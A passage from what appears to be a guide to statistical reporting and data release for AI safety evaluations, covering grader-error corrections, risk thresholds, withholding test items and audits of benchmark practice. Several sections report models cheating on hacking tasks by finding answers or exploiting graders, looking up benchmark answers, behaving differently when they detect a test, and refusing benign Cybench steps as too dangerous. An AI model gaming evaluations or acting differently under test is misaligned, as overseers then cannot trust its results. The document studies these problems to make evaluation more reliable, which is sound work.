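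Later researchers have worked on measuring the small probabilities themselves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference in probability. A harmful response that is 10,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops the same idea and points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure will occur. The method requires the probabilities of whole responses under both versions, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

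### How grader errors distort a low rate

A finding of zero failures is only as reliable as the method used to detect them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. For a grader, thoroughness means sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags. If a grader flags none of 200 responses but would catch only half of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to 3%.

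The opposite error matters more when the grader does flag some responses. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the grader correctly clears. Because nearly all the responses are harmless, even a small error rate among them can produce more flags than the real failures do. The share of responses that the grader flags is

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

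Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flagged the 16 responses in the original refusal test, or 8%, and that it catches 90% of real failures and clears 96% of harmless responses (its specificity). The corrected rate is 0.04/0.86, or about 4.7%. About eight of the 16 flags are likely to be real failures, and the grader has probably missed one more. If its specificity is 92% instead of 96%, the corrected rate is zero, because 200 harmless responses would produce 16 false flags.

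Percentage agreement between the grader and people hides this problem. If the true failure rate is 5%, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. The report should give sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of human-checked responses used to calculate each.

### The uncertainty that the correction adds

The team has to estimate the grader's accuracy from responses that people have also marked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes both sources:

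SE² = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the fraction of the n responses that were flagged, r is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. People have labeled m₀ responses as harmless and m₁ as real failures.

If the team knew the grader's accuracy exactly, the corrected rate of 4.7% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. If it estimated the accuracy from 100 harmless responses and 100 failures, the standard error would be 3.1 points. The 95% interval would then run from 0% to about 11%, even before allowing for the groups. Testing more requests would not bring that standard error below 2.2 points, because the uncertainty about the grader would remain.

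The team can reduce that uncertainty by choosing which responses people mark. At a low failure rate, the uncertainty depends far more on the grader's specificity than on its sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work would have the team mark about seven harmless responses for each failure in this example. With 200 marked responses in total, this split lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.8 points.

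The team could also have people mark all 200 test responses instead of using the grader. With a true rate of 4.7%, the standard error would be only 1.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of human marks and found that a corrected grader is most likely to do better than people alone when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven language model graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot responses, did better than people alone. For a small refusal test with few failures, human marking is usually the better choice. An automated grader is useful when there are far more responses than people can read.

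### Prediction-powered inference

For a large test, prediction-powered inference combines many grader marks with a few human ones. The grader marks every response, people mark a random sample, and the team uses the sample to measure the grader's average error:

estimate = grader's rate on all responses + (human rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the grader flags 8.0% of 2,000 responses. In a random sample of 200 of them, it flags 8.5%, while human reviewers find failures in 5.0%, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 8.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 4.5%.

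A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The method sets λ to the value that minimizes the standard error. With the accuracy assumed above, λ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 4.75%. The standard error is about 1.15 points, compared with 1.5 from the human marks alone. The gain is modest, but the automated marks cost little.

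As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers the gain worth having when the squared correlation between the grader's marks and human marks is at least 0.4, and considers a grader too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in this example is about 0.45. Arawjo also refuses to compute results from fewer than 15 human marks. That minimum is too low for rare failures, because at a 5% failure rate a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no failures.

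The Rogan–Gladen correction can use human-marked responses from another test with a different failure rate, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference requires the marked responses to be representative of the test being reported. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives biased results when the failure rates differ, so they prefer Rogan–Gladen.

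However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's accuracy can vary greatly between the models it grades. On a set of biology questions, a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model, but one grader's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same grader accuracy figures for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate human marks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The grader was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no correction can do much when a grader is that inaccurate.

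The errors grow because both the uncertainty and any mismatch in accuracy are divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number is 0.86 for the grader in the refusal test but was 0.09 for the biology grader on Gemma's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting it with an interval for each model, and weakening the claim when it is low or differs between models. For safety tests, the soundest design is to have people mark a random sample of responses from the same model and test. This provides the representative sample required for prediction-powered inference, without assuming that the grader has the same error rates on every model.

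### Comparing a result with a risk threshold

Suppose the developer has said it will release a model only if the failure rate is below 10%. The original result of 8% seems to pass, but the 95% interval that allows for the groups runs from 3.6% to 17.0%. A threshold should apply to the unfavourable end of the interval, which for a failure rate is the upper end. For a refusal rate it is the lower end. There are three possible outcomes:

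- if the whole interval is below 10%, the model passes
- if the whole interval is above 10%, it fails
- if the interval includes 10%, the result is inconclusive

An inconclusive result means the test was too small to decide. It is not a pass, and reporting it as "we found no evidence that the rate exceeds 10%" would be misleading. The developer should decide before the test how to respond to an inconclusive result, such as with a larger test on new requests, stronger safeguards or a delay. If an inconclusive result leads to release anyway, the threshold has no effect, and the developer has a reason to run small tests.

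*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses a clear rule. An evaluation procedure passes if the upper bound on its rate of false signals is below 20%, a tolerance fixed in advance. The procedure raised no false signals in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so it passed. Counting the components separately under each test condition would have given 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the decision was based on the 20 components.

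A team that requires zero failures will often reject a good model. The table shows three rules that each keep the upper bound at or below 1%, and how often a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass each one.

| Failures allowed | Independent requests needed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The team has to choose one row before the test. If it runs 299 requests and extends the test to 473 whenever it finds exactly one failure, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. It would pass even more often if the team were willing to extend the test again.

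The strength of evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A test with no failures then has to lower those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 independent trials. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. This is sensible, but a developer should then say that its test can't determine whether the failure rate is acceptable, instead of listing zero failures as support.

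A report on the retrained model could read:

> The model refused all 200 requests, with one attempt at each. People read every response. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate for requests of this kind is 1.5% if the requests are independent, and 7.2% if each group of five counts as one request. Before the test, we set a limit of 2% and chose to use the more cautious bound. The result is therefore inconclusive, and we will test 150 new, unrelated requests before deciding on release.

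If the model refuses all 150 of the new requests, their own upper bound will be just under 2%.

### What tests on chosen requests can't bound

Like the earlier intervals for requests of this kind, these bounds treat the test requests as a random sample. Critics object that safety teams choose their requests, often because they expect them to cause trouble, so the bounds are weak evidence about real use. Kaur argues that a model could refuse every kind of request in the test and comply with every kind that real users send, and no number of test requests would rule this out. The bounds apply to real use only if someone can argue that the test requests resemble those real users send.

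Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real messages. This shows, unsurprisingly, that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

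A test made up of harmful requests overstates how often an average conversation goes wrong, because most users never send such requests. It may also understate what a skilled attacker can do, because the attacker will look for wordings the team didn't think of. If the model recognises the test and behaves better during it, a clean result would be even weaker evidence of safety.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of harm, and combining it with an estimate of how common the tested kind of request is. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages a day and one in 10,000 is a harmful request of the kind tested. A failure rate of 8% then means about 800 failures a day. If one in 1,000 is such a request, it means about 8,000. The estimate of how common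 these requests are can easily be more uncertain than the failure rate, and the interval for the failure rate doesn't include that uncertainty.

The objection limits the claim, but the same 200 requests can still show that an update has weakened a safeguard, and a single confirmed failure proves that failure is possible, however the requests were sampled. For claims about ordinary use, Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past conversations or a small trial release. Such a sample is much more realistic, but it can't include attacks that people invent after the release.

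## Releasing code, logs and data, and deciding what to withhold

The intervals and bounds in the last few sections depend on which requests belong together and on whether the grader marked each response correctly. Readers need the team's data, not just a score, to check either, but releasing some of that data could help an attacker or spoil the next test.

### What each artifact lets a reader do

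The scores for each item should come first, because they take almost no effort to publish and let a reader recompute the confidence interval. Full logs, including transcripts, let a reader check the grading and look for problems that don't show up in the scores. Code with a pinned environment lets another team run the test again.

A rerun can't replace the logs. It produces new responses, so it can't show whether the grader marked the old ones correctly, and it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model. It can also be expensive. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeating the evaluations in its public collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding agent evaluations. Released code also doesn't always run, as the next section describes.

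For the refusal test, the item-level scores fit in a small table. A 1 means that the model complied.

| Group | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

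A reader can use these rows to recalculate the clustered standard error of 3.3 points. Without the group labels, the same scores would give only 1.9 points. The table contains no request text, so the team can publish it even if the requests have to stay secret.

### Inspect logs and Every Eval Ever

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, writes a log for every test run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log records the task, model, settings, token use, errors and overall results, along with the input, output, target answer and score for every item. If someone later corrects a score, Inspect can keep a record of the change. It can also read the settings and overall scores separately from the items, which makes it easier to publish those results and settings while restricting access to the items.

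A team that plans to release its Inspect logs should check two defaults. Inspect saves the raw messages to and from the provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so a complete record requires full logging. It also numbers items automatically, and the numbers stop matching between runs if the order changes. Giving each item its own identifier avoids this. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn the logs into tables, which readers can use to recompute a confidence interval.

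Other organisations have adopted the format. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research expected that moving its existing tests might take weeks, but considered Inspect the obvious candidate for a shared framework. Docent, a transcript search tool from the research organisation Transluce, can import Inspect logs.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results from any source, with a public repository. Each record covers one run and lists who ran it, whether they were independent of the developer, how they accessed the model, the settings used, and the results with any standard error or confidence interval. An optional second file holds the prompts, responses and scores for each item. Converters translate logs from Inspect and two other popular tools into the format. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, and the EvalEval Coalition uses it as a source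 for another reporting project, Evaluation Cards.

The repository accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results, so many records lack basic settings. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give a temperature, and converters cannot recover settings that were never saved. The repository also keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, one Llama model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because two teams used different evaluation software.

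### Why a score needs its transcripts

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) shows how transcripts can change how a low score should be interpreted. The team, which included researchers from UK AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, ten times and got unexpectedly low scores. They then read some of the transcripts and found that models had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A reader with only the scores would have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

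They first tried to measure how common this was by searching for words such as "sorry", but the search missed many refusals. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared its labels with a person's. They recommend that people also read a sample of the transcripts that such a tool does not flag, because otherwise nobody can tell how much it misses.

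Faulty tasks can lower a score too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents on 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had language models review the transcripts, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, an ambiguous instruction or a grading error. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

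That rise comes mostly from dividing by fewer tasks. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is about 10 tasks, and so is 40.0% on 25, so agents almost never passed the excluded tasks five times out of five. This would happen if the excluded tasks were impossible as graded, but also if they were sound and very hard. The reasons that Kirgis and colleagues published for each exclusion are better evidence that the tasks were faulty. A separate review by researchers at Amazon reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks. Language models were less reliable. The manual review found faults in only 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged.

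Transcripts can also show differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough.

Unlike faulty tasks, cheating raises a score. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for agents that had passed a task by finding the answer or exploiting the grader. This happened in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on an internal test of software vulnerabilities. A rate of 0.3% hardly changes an average, but someone who read 50 random transcripts would have an 86% chance of missing the problem entirely. CAISI therefore suggests using AI tools to search all the transcripts, and encourages evaluators to report how they reviewed them.

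According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. Asking the models about it afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat, though a review like this can't establish that for certain.

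The rule for counting cheating had its largest effect on a published number in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval around 11.3 hours does not include uncertainty about how to count cheating.

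### Three reasons to withhold, and what to release instead

Some tests contain dangerous information, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons. The Canadian post for the AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators publish how they wrote and validated such a test, along with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. For the refusal test, the metadata could include the number of requests in each risk category. A synthetic example would have the same form as a real request without its dangerous details. Readers could then tell what kind of test it was, but only a vetted reviewer who had seen the real requests could judge their quality.

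A second reason to withhold material is that it can reveal attack methods. A transcript of a successful attack contains both the prompt that worked and the harmful response. These details should go only to the developer and trusted bodies, as the Canadian institute proposes. The team also has to consider what readers could infer from the rest of the release. For instance, a table of success rates by named technique would show attackers which techniques to try first.

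The third reason to withhold test items is contamination, which happens when published items end up in the training data of later models. One partial remedy is a canary string, a unique piece of text that the team puts in every published file. Developers can filter out files that contain it, and others can check whether a model has learned it. Both methods fail if someone copies the items without the string.

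A held-out set of private items gives better protection, because a model that does much better on the public items has probably trained on them. The post gives no exact number to hold out, but says it must be a large proportion, since developers can use the published items to generate similar training data. A small test may have too few items to compare the two sets. Suppose the refusal team publishes 20 of its 40 groups, and a later model refuses every request in those groups but complies with 8% of the private requests. After accounting for the grouping of requests, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance.

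Contamination is a bigger problem for a refusal test than for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that has trained on the requests in a refusal test looks safer than it is. Training on the answers to a weapons test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least leads to caution.

The reasons for withholding conflict when it comes to the developer, who needs to see failures in order to fix them but should not see the held-out requests. The refusal team could divide its material like this:

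| Artifact | Public | Vetted reviewers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with group labels | All | All | All |
| Code, settings and grader's instructions | All | All | All |
| Requests | A description and three synthetic examples | All | 20 of the 40 groups |
| Responses | A summary of the failures | All | Those for the same 20 groups |
| Attack prompts, if any | A general description | All | Those not in the held-out set |

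If the team tests the model through the developer's servers, the developer still receives the held-out requests, so the team needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them or train on them.

### What a private test can still prove

The faults in τ-Bench Airline are a good argument for making test tasks public. Two teams independently found many of the same errors because they could read the tasks. A private test with as many errors would keep producing wrong scores until its owner noticed them.

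There is also good evidence for keeping benchmark answers secret. CAISI cites an experiment by Scale AI, which found that models were looking up answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

A private test can still support a comparison between models. If one organisation runs every model on the same secret items under the same conditions, the paired difference in scores is sound evidence of how the models compare on those items, and an improvement can't come from learning published answers. A vetted reviewer can also confirm that a particular failure happened. But outsiders can't judge whether the items measure what their owner claims, so they have to rely on the owner's competence and independence.

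The owner of a private test can reduce how much readers must take on trust. It can publish a hash of the test file before the first run, so that it can later prove the items weren't changed. It can have a second team grade a sample of the responses. It can also replace the items every year or two and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can eventually check their quality. For most safety tests, the best compromise seems to be publishing the code and item-level scores while keeping some or all of the requests private.

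### What happened when other teams reran published tests

Most of the documented reruns concern capabilities. The broadest experience comes from Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that volunteers rebuild from published papers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the collection's first eight months, when it grew to more than 70 tests, including Cybench and AgentHarm. Contributors run a leading model on at least part of each new test and investigate if its score differs from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were "fairly common", because papers omitted details such as the temperature or the exact version of the service used. Some of the original code also had bugs.

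Cost limits weaken this check, because contributors often run only a random 10–20% of the items or spend at most $100. With 40 items from a 200-item test and a model that scores about 50%, a perfect copy of the test would give a score more than 5 percentage points from the published one about half the time. With so few items, neither a match nor a mismatch is good evidence of whether the copy is correct. Abbas and colleagues could not always run even this check on private test sets, because there is no standard way to get access to them.

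According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the nonprofit that now maintains the collection asks anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that show it. This is sensible, since a log lets the maintainers see whether the fault lies in the test, the model or the user's settings.

Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of test results, and compared each item's new score with the official one. They could not compare any items on one benchmark, because a change in the order of the data had made the same instructions select different examples. On another, Pythia's official responses were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling. Some smaller differences remained unexplained. Average scores alone would have shown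 a difference, but not which of these causes was responsible.

AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Some published results may therefore make models look safer than they are, though nobody has reported by how much. Another team running the same code would have reproduced the flaw along with the score, so someone had to read what the model saw to find it.

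## How often published benchmarks meet these norms

Since late 2024, researchers have published six audits of AI benchmarks or their scores. Each covers different benchmarks and only some of the practices described earlier. Together they show that few benchmark papers report uncertainty and that public records of most results lack basic settings. Two of the six focus on safety benchmarks, but neither gives the number that report a confidence interval or repeat their runs.

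### Error bars and statistical tests

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. It found that most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance and that their results were not easy to replicate. This sample shows that the problem exists, but it is too small to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

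Bean and colleagues write in their results that 16.0% of the benchmarks "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". In their recommendations, they shorten this to "conducted any statistical testing". The first wording is closer to what the reviewers recorded. They answered an open question about each paper's statistical methods, and the question's examples included "mean and variance". The 16.0%, or about 71 papers, therefore probably includes some that gave only a standard deviation, and the share with a confidence interval or a significance test is probably lower.

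The accuracy of the 16.0% is hard to judge because the published figures for agreement between reviewers cover 30 questions but not the one about statistical methods. Pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and gave the same answer 68% of the time on average. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured, which is hardly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

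The figure also comes mostly from tests of what models can do. About 36 of the benchmarks (8.1%) were about alignment, and Bean and colleagues give no separate figure for the statistics in those papers. Their review excludes benchmarks from specialised conferences and those that companies released without peer review.

A paper may report a confidence interval without having the random sample of items that the interval assumes. According to Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used no other method. These figures are rough, because the sampling question was among those reviewers agreed on least.

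### Why 94% of safety benchmarks "acknowledge uncertainty"

Yu and colleagues found that 198 of 210 safety benchmarks, or 94%, acknowledged uncertainty. A benchmark counted if its paper named any source of variation, such as random sampling or disagreement between graders, so this figure measures something different from the 16%. Most papers named the source in a disclaimer. A one-sentence warning that results may change between runs would have been enough, even if the team had run the test only once.

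Yu and colleagues write that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals. They name StrongREJECT, a test of attacks on models' safeguards, as an exception, and ProsocialDialog as an example of repeated runs. They don't count how many benchmarks follow either practice. Their appendix, which records how they coded each benchmark, has a column for acknowledging uncertainty but none for confidence intervals, repeated runs or seeds.

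Their other well-known figure is that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. They object that such scores treat mild and severe failures alike. This is a fair criticism of how benchmarks measure harm, but it isn't evidence of poor statistics. Confidence intervals are easiest to calculate for pass-or-fail scores, and readers can do it themselves if the items are independent and the paper says how many there are.

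One author coded all 210 benchmarks and a second checked the codes. This check catches mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. They also define safety broadly enough to include a collection of driving-accident videos and a 2018 paper on discrimination in automated predictions, so the percentages cover more than tests of chatbots and agents.

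They assessed one benchmark, AIR 2024, in much more detail. It measures how often models refuse requests in risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. It fully met 7 of the 37 items on Yu and colleagues' checklist, partly met 15 and missed 15. AIR 2024 reports good agreement between its language model grader and human judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect). But it reports refusal rates, such as 89%, without confidence intervals.

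Yu and colleagues' own demonstration benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, has a similar gap. They documented the settings and averaged three runs, but gave no confidence intervals for the main results. Their language model grader agreed with an expert on 23 of 30 responses (77%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 59% to 88%).

Counting how many safety benchmarks report intervals and repeat their runs would not take much work. If a team read a random 50 of the 210 papers and found intervals in 16% of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their audit to take roughly an hour per paper, so two people could each read all 50 papers in a little over a week.

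### Which settings the papers disclose

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited 12 well-known benchmarks, using the paper that introduced each one and its public code repository. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older tests with fixed questions. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each field, for no, partial or full disclosure.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
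|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of running the test | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Leaving out the field for scaffolds and environments, which applies only to agents, would lower the agent average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down. The gap between the agent papers and the older ones comes from the fields for benchmark version, cost and failure counts. The agent papers did marginally better on sampling settings.

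The zero for cost matters because a reader who knows neither the cost nor the number of attempts can't tell whether an agent solved a task on its first try or after a thousand tries. No agent paper received full marks in the scaffold field, partly because none identified its container by digest.

One auditor scored all the papers, once each, and some of the scores are inconsistent. SWE-bench reports always taking the most likely token and generating one answer per problem. It received half a point for sampling settings, partly because it didn't name the inference engine, but AgentBench received a full point with the same omission. The auditor scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and repository introductions because the web versions of the papers failed to load.

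These problems hardly affect the overall result, because moving one score by half a point changes the agent average by only about 0.01. The choice of papers matters more, since agent papers ranged from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench, and eight other papers could easily have averaged higher or lower. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, and teams that used them later may have disclosed more.

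### Missing settings in 50,461 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used software instead of human readers to measure reporting on a much larger scale. They combined the public records in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. In June 2026 their collection held results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, grouped into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure such as accuracy.

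Of these combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting. For most benchmarks, the software checked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, it also checked for the evaluation plan and limits, and found neither in any record.

The 96.5% figure describes the database and may not hold for the original reports. Many of the records come from leaderboards, which may list only a score even when the original paper gives the temperature in an appendix. Nobody has checked how often this happens. Tracing a random sample of a few hundred incomplete records back to their sources would give a good estimate.

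The test was too lenient in another respect, because the software did not check for seeds, hardware or settings that make the arithmetic repeatable. A record with a temperature and a token limit passes even if nobody could repeat the run exactly. The true share of results with enough information for a close repeat could therefore be higher or lower than 3.5%.

In the same audit, the median benchmark had only three of the 28 fields in the audit's reporting format (10.7%). This figure needs even more care, because it mainly reflects missing description cards. The collection had a card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For GPT-5's results, benchmarks with a card averaged 93% of the fields, compared with 11% for those without one. The benchmarks without cards may be well documented elsewhere.

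### Whether the code runs

Complete settings are of little use if the code doesn't run. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 safety benchmarks that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks covered attacks on models' safeguards, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently followed each repository's instructions on a server with four GPUs. They gave up if the code still didn't run after four hours.

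Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Ran after the testers changed something | 9 (29%) |
| Did not run | 3 (10%) |
| Repository had no code to run | 3 (10%) |
| No accessible repository | 4 (13%) |

Of the 24 benchmarks with code that Chu and colleagues tested, half ran without changes. The most common faults were mismatched package versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' own computers. Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of the repositories require changes before they run, but that figure overstates the problem because it includes the seven benchmarks with no code to test.

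Only five benchmarks (16%) had a flawless installation guide. Another four had a working guide that left out version numbers, 14 had a guide with errors or gaps, and one had no useful guide. Code that ran still took about two hours on average to debug and run. Other users would probably have more trouble, because both testers knew the field and Chu and colleagues counted the better of their two results.

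Faulty code can also make scores harder to compare. When OpenAI released version 1.0 of its Python library, programs written for earlier versions stopped working unless they specified which version to install. Each new user of an affected benchmark then had to repair it separately. Two teams that report results on the same benchmark may have made different repairs without reporting them.

The testers checked whether the example scripts ran, not whether they reproduced the published scores. So at the time of the test, at most 39% of these benchmarks had scores that another team could have reproduced with the released code unchanged. The true share could be much lower, because volunteers who rebuild tests for Inspect Evals often found scores that differed from the published ones.

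Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over time in whether the code ran. But they divided the benchmarks into half-year groups of 2, 9, 16 and 3, which are so small that the comparison could miss a large change. The only significant trend was in how many benchmarks had an installation guide, and it depends on a single benchmark from early 2023 that lacked one. There are too few data to show whether benchmarks improved, and the data end in 2024.

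### How often two organisations get the same score

Most published scores have never been publicly checked by anyone else. In the Evaluation Cards collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Other teams may have repeated some of these tests without publishing the results, or published them in places the database doesn't cover, so 98.2% probably overstates the share that nobody else has repeated. But independent repeats are probably still uncommon.

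Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures for how often scores differ by more than 5% when several parties have reported them.

The lower figure, 7.2%, comes from the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party. In about 65 of them, scores disagreed on at least one measure. The higher figure, 51.9%, comes from the 181 cases in which several organisations had published a score for the same model on the same measure. The scores disagreed in 94 of these.

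Both figures can be right because most of the 900 pairs seem to have no comparable scores. For example, one organisation may have reported accuracy and the other a different measure. Such pairs can't show a difference, but they still count in the denominator of the 7.2%. The 51.9% is the better figure for how often comparable scores differ.

Even then, results can disagree without anybody having made a mistake. Chance alone can produce a gap larger than the 5% threshold, since two different answers on a 30-problem mathematics test change the score by 6.7 percentage points. Different scaffolds and settings also produce real differences. Organisations may be more likely to retest a model when a score looks odd, which would make disagreements more common among retested results than among the rest.

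Some of the disagreements may come from the database itself. The same model or benchmark often has several names, which software has to match. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names each for models, measures and benchmarks, the software had handled 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the measures and 77.4% of the benchmarks. Treating two benchmarks as one can create a disagreement that doesn't exist, while splitting one benchmark into two can hide a real disagreement.

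In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models. The 41-point gap is far too large to be chance, but without the exact model version, nobody can tell whether the results conflict.

### What the audits measured and what they missed

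The table lists the clearest figure for each norm. "Not measured" marks norms for which these audits give no figure.

| Norm | Clearest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
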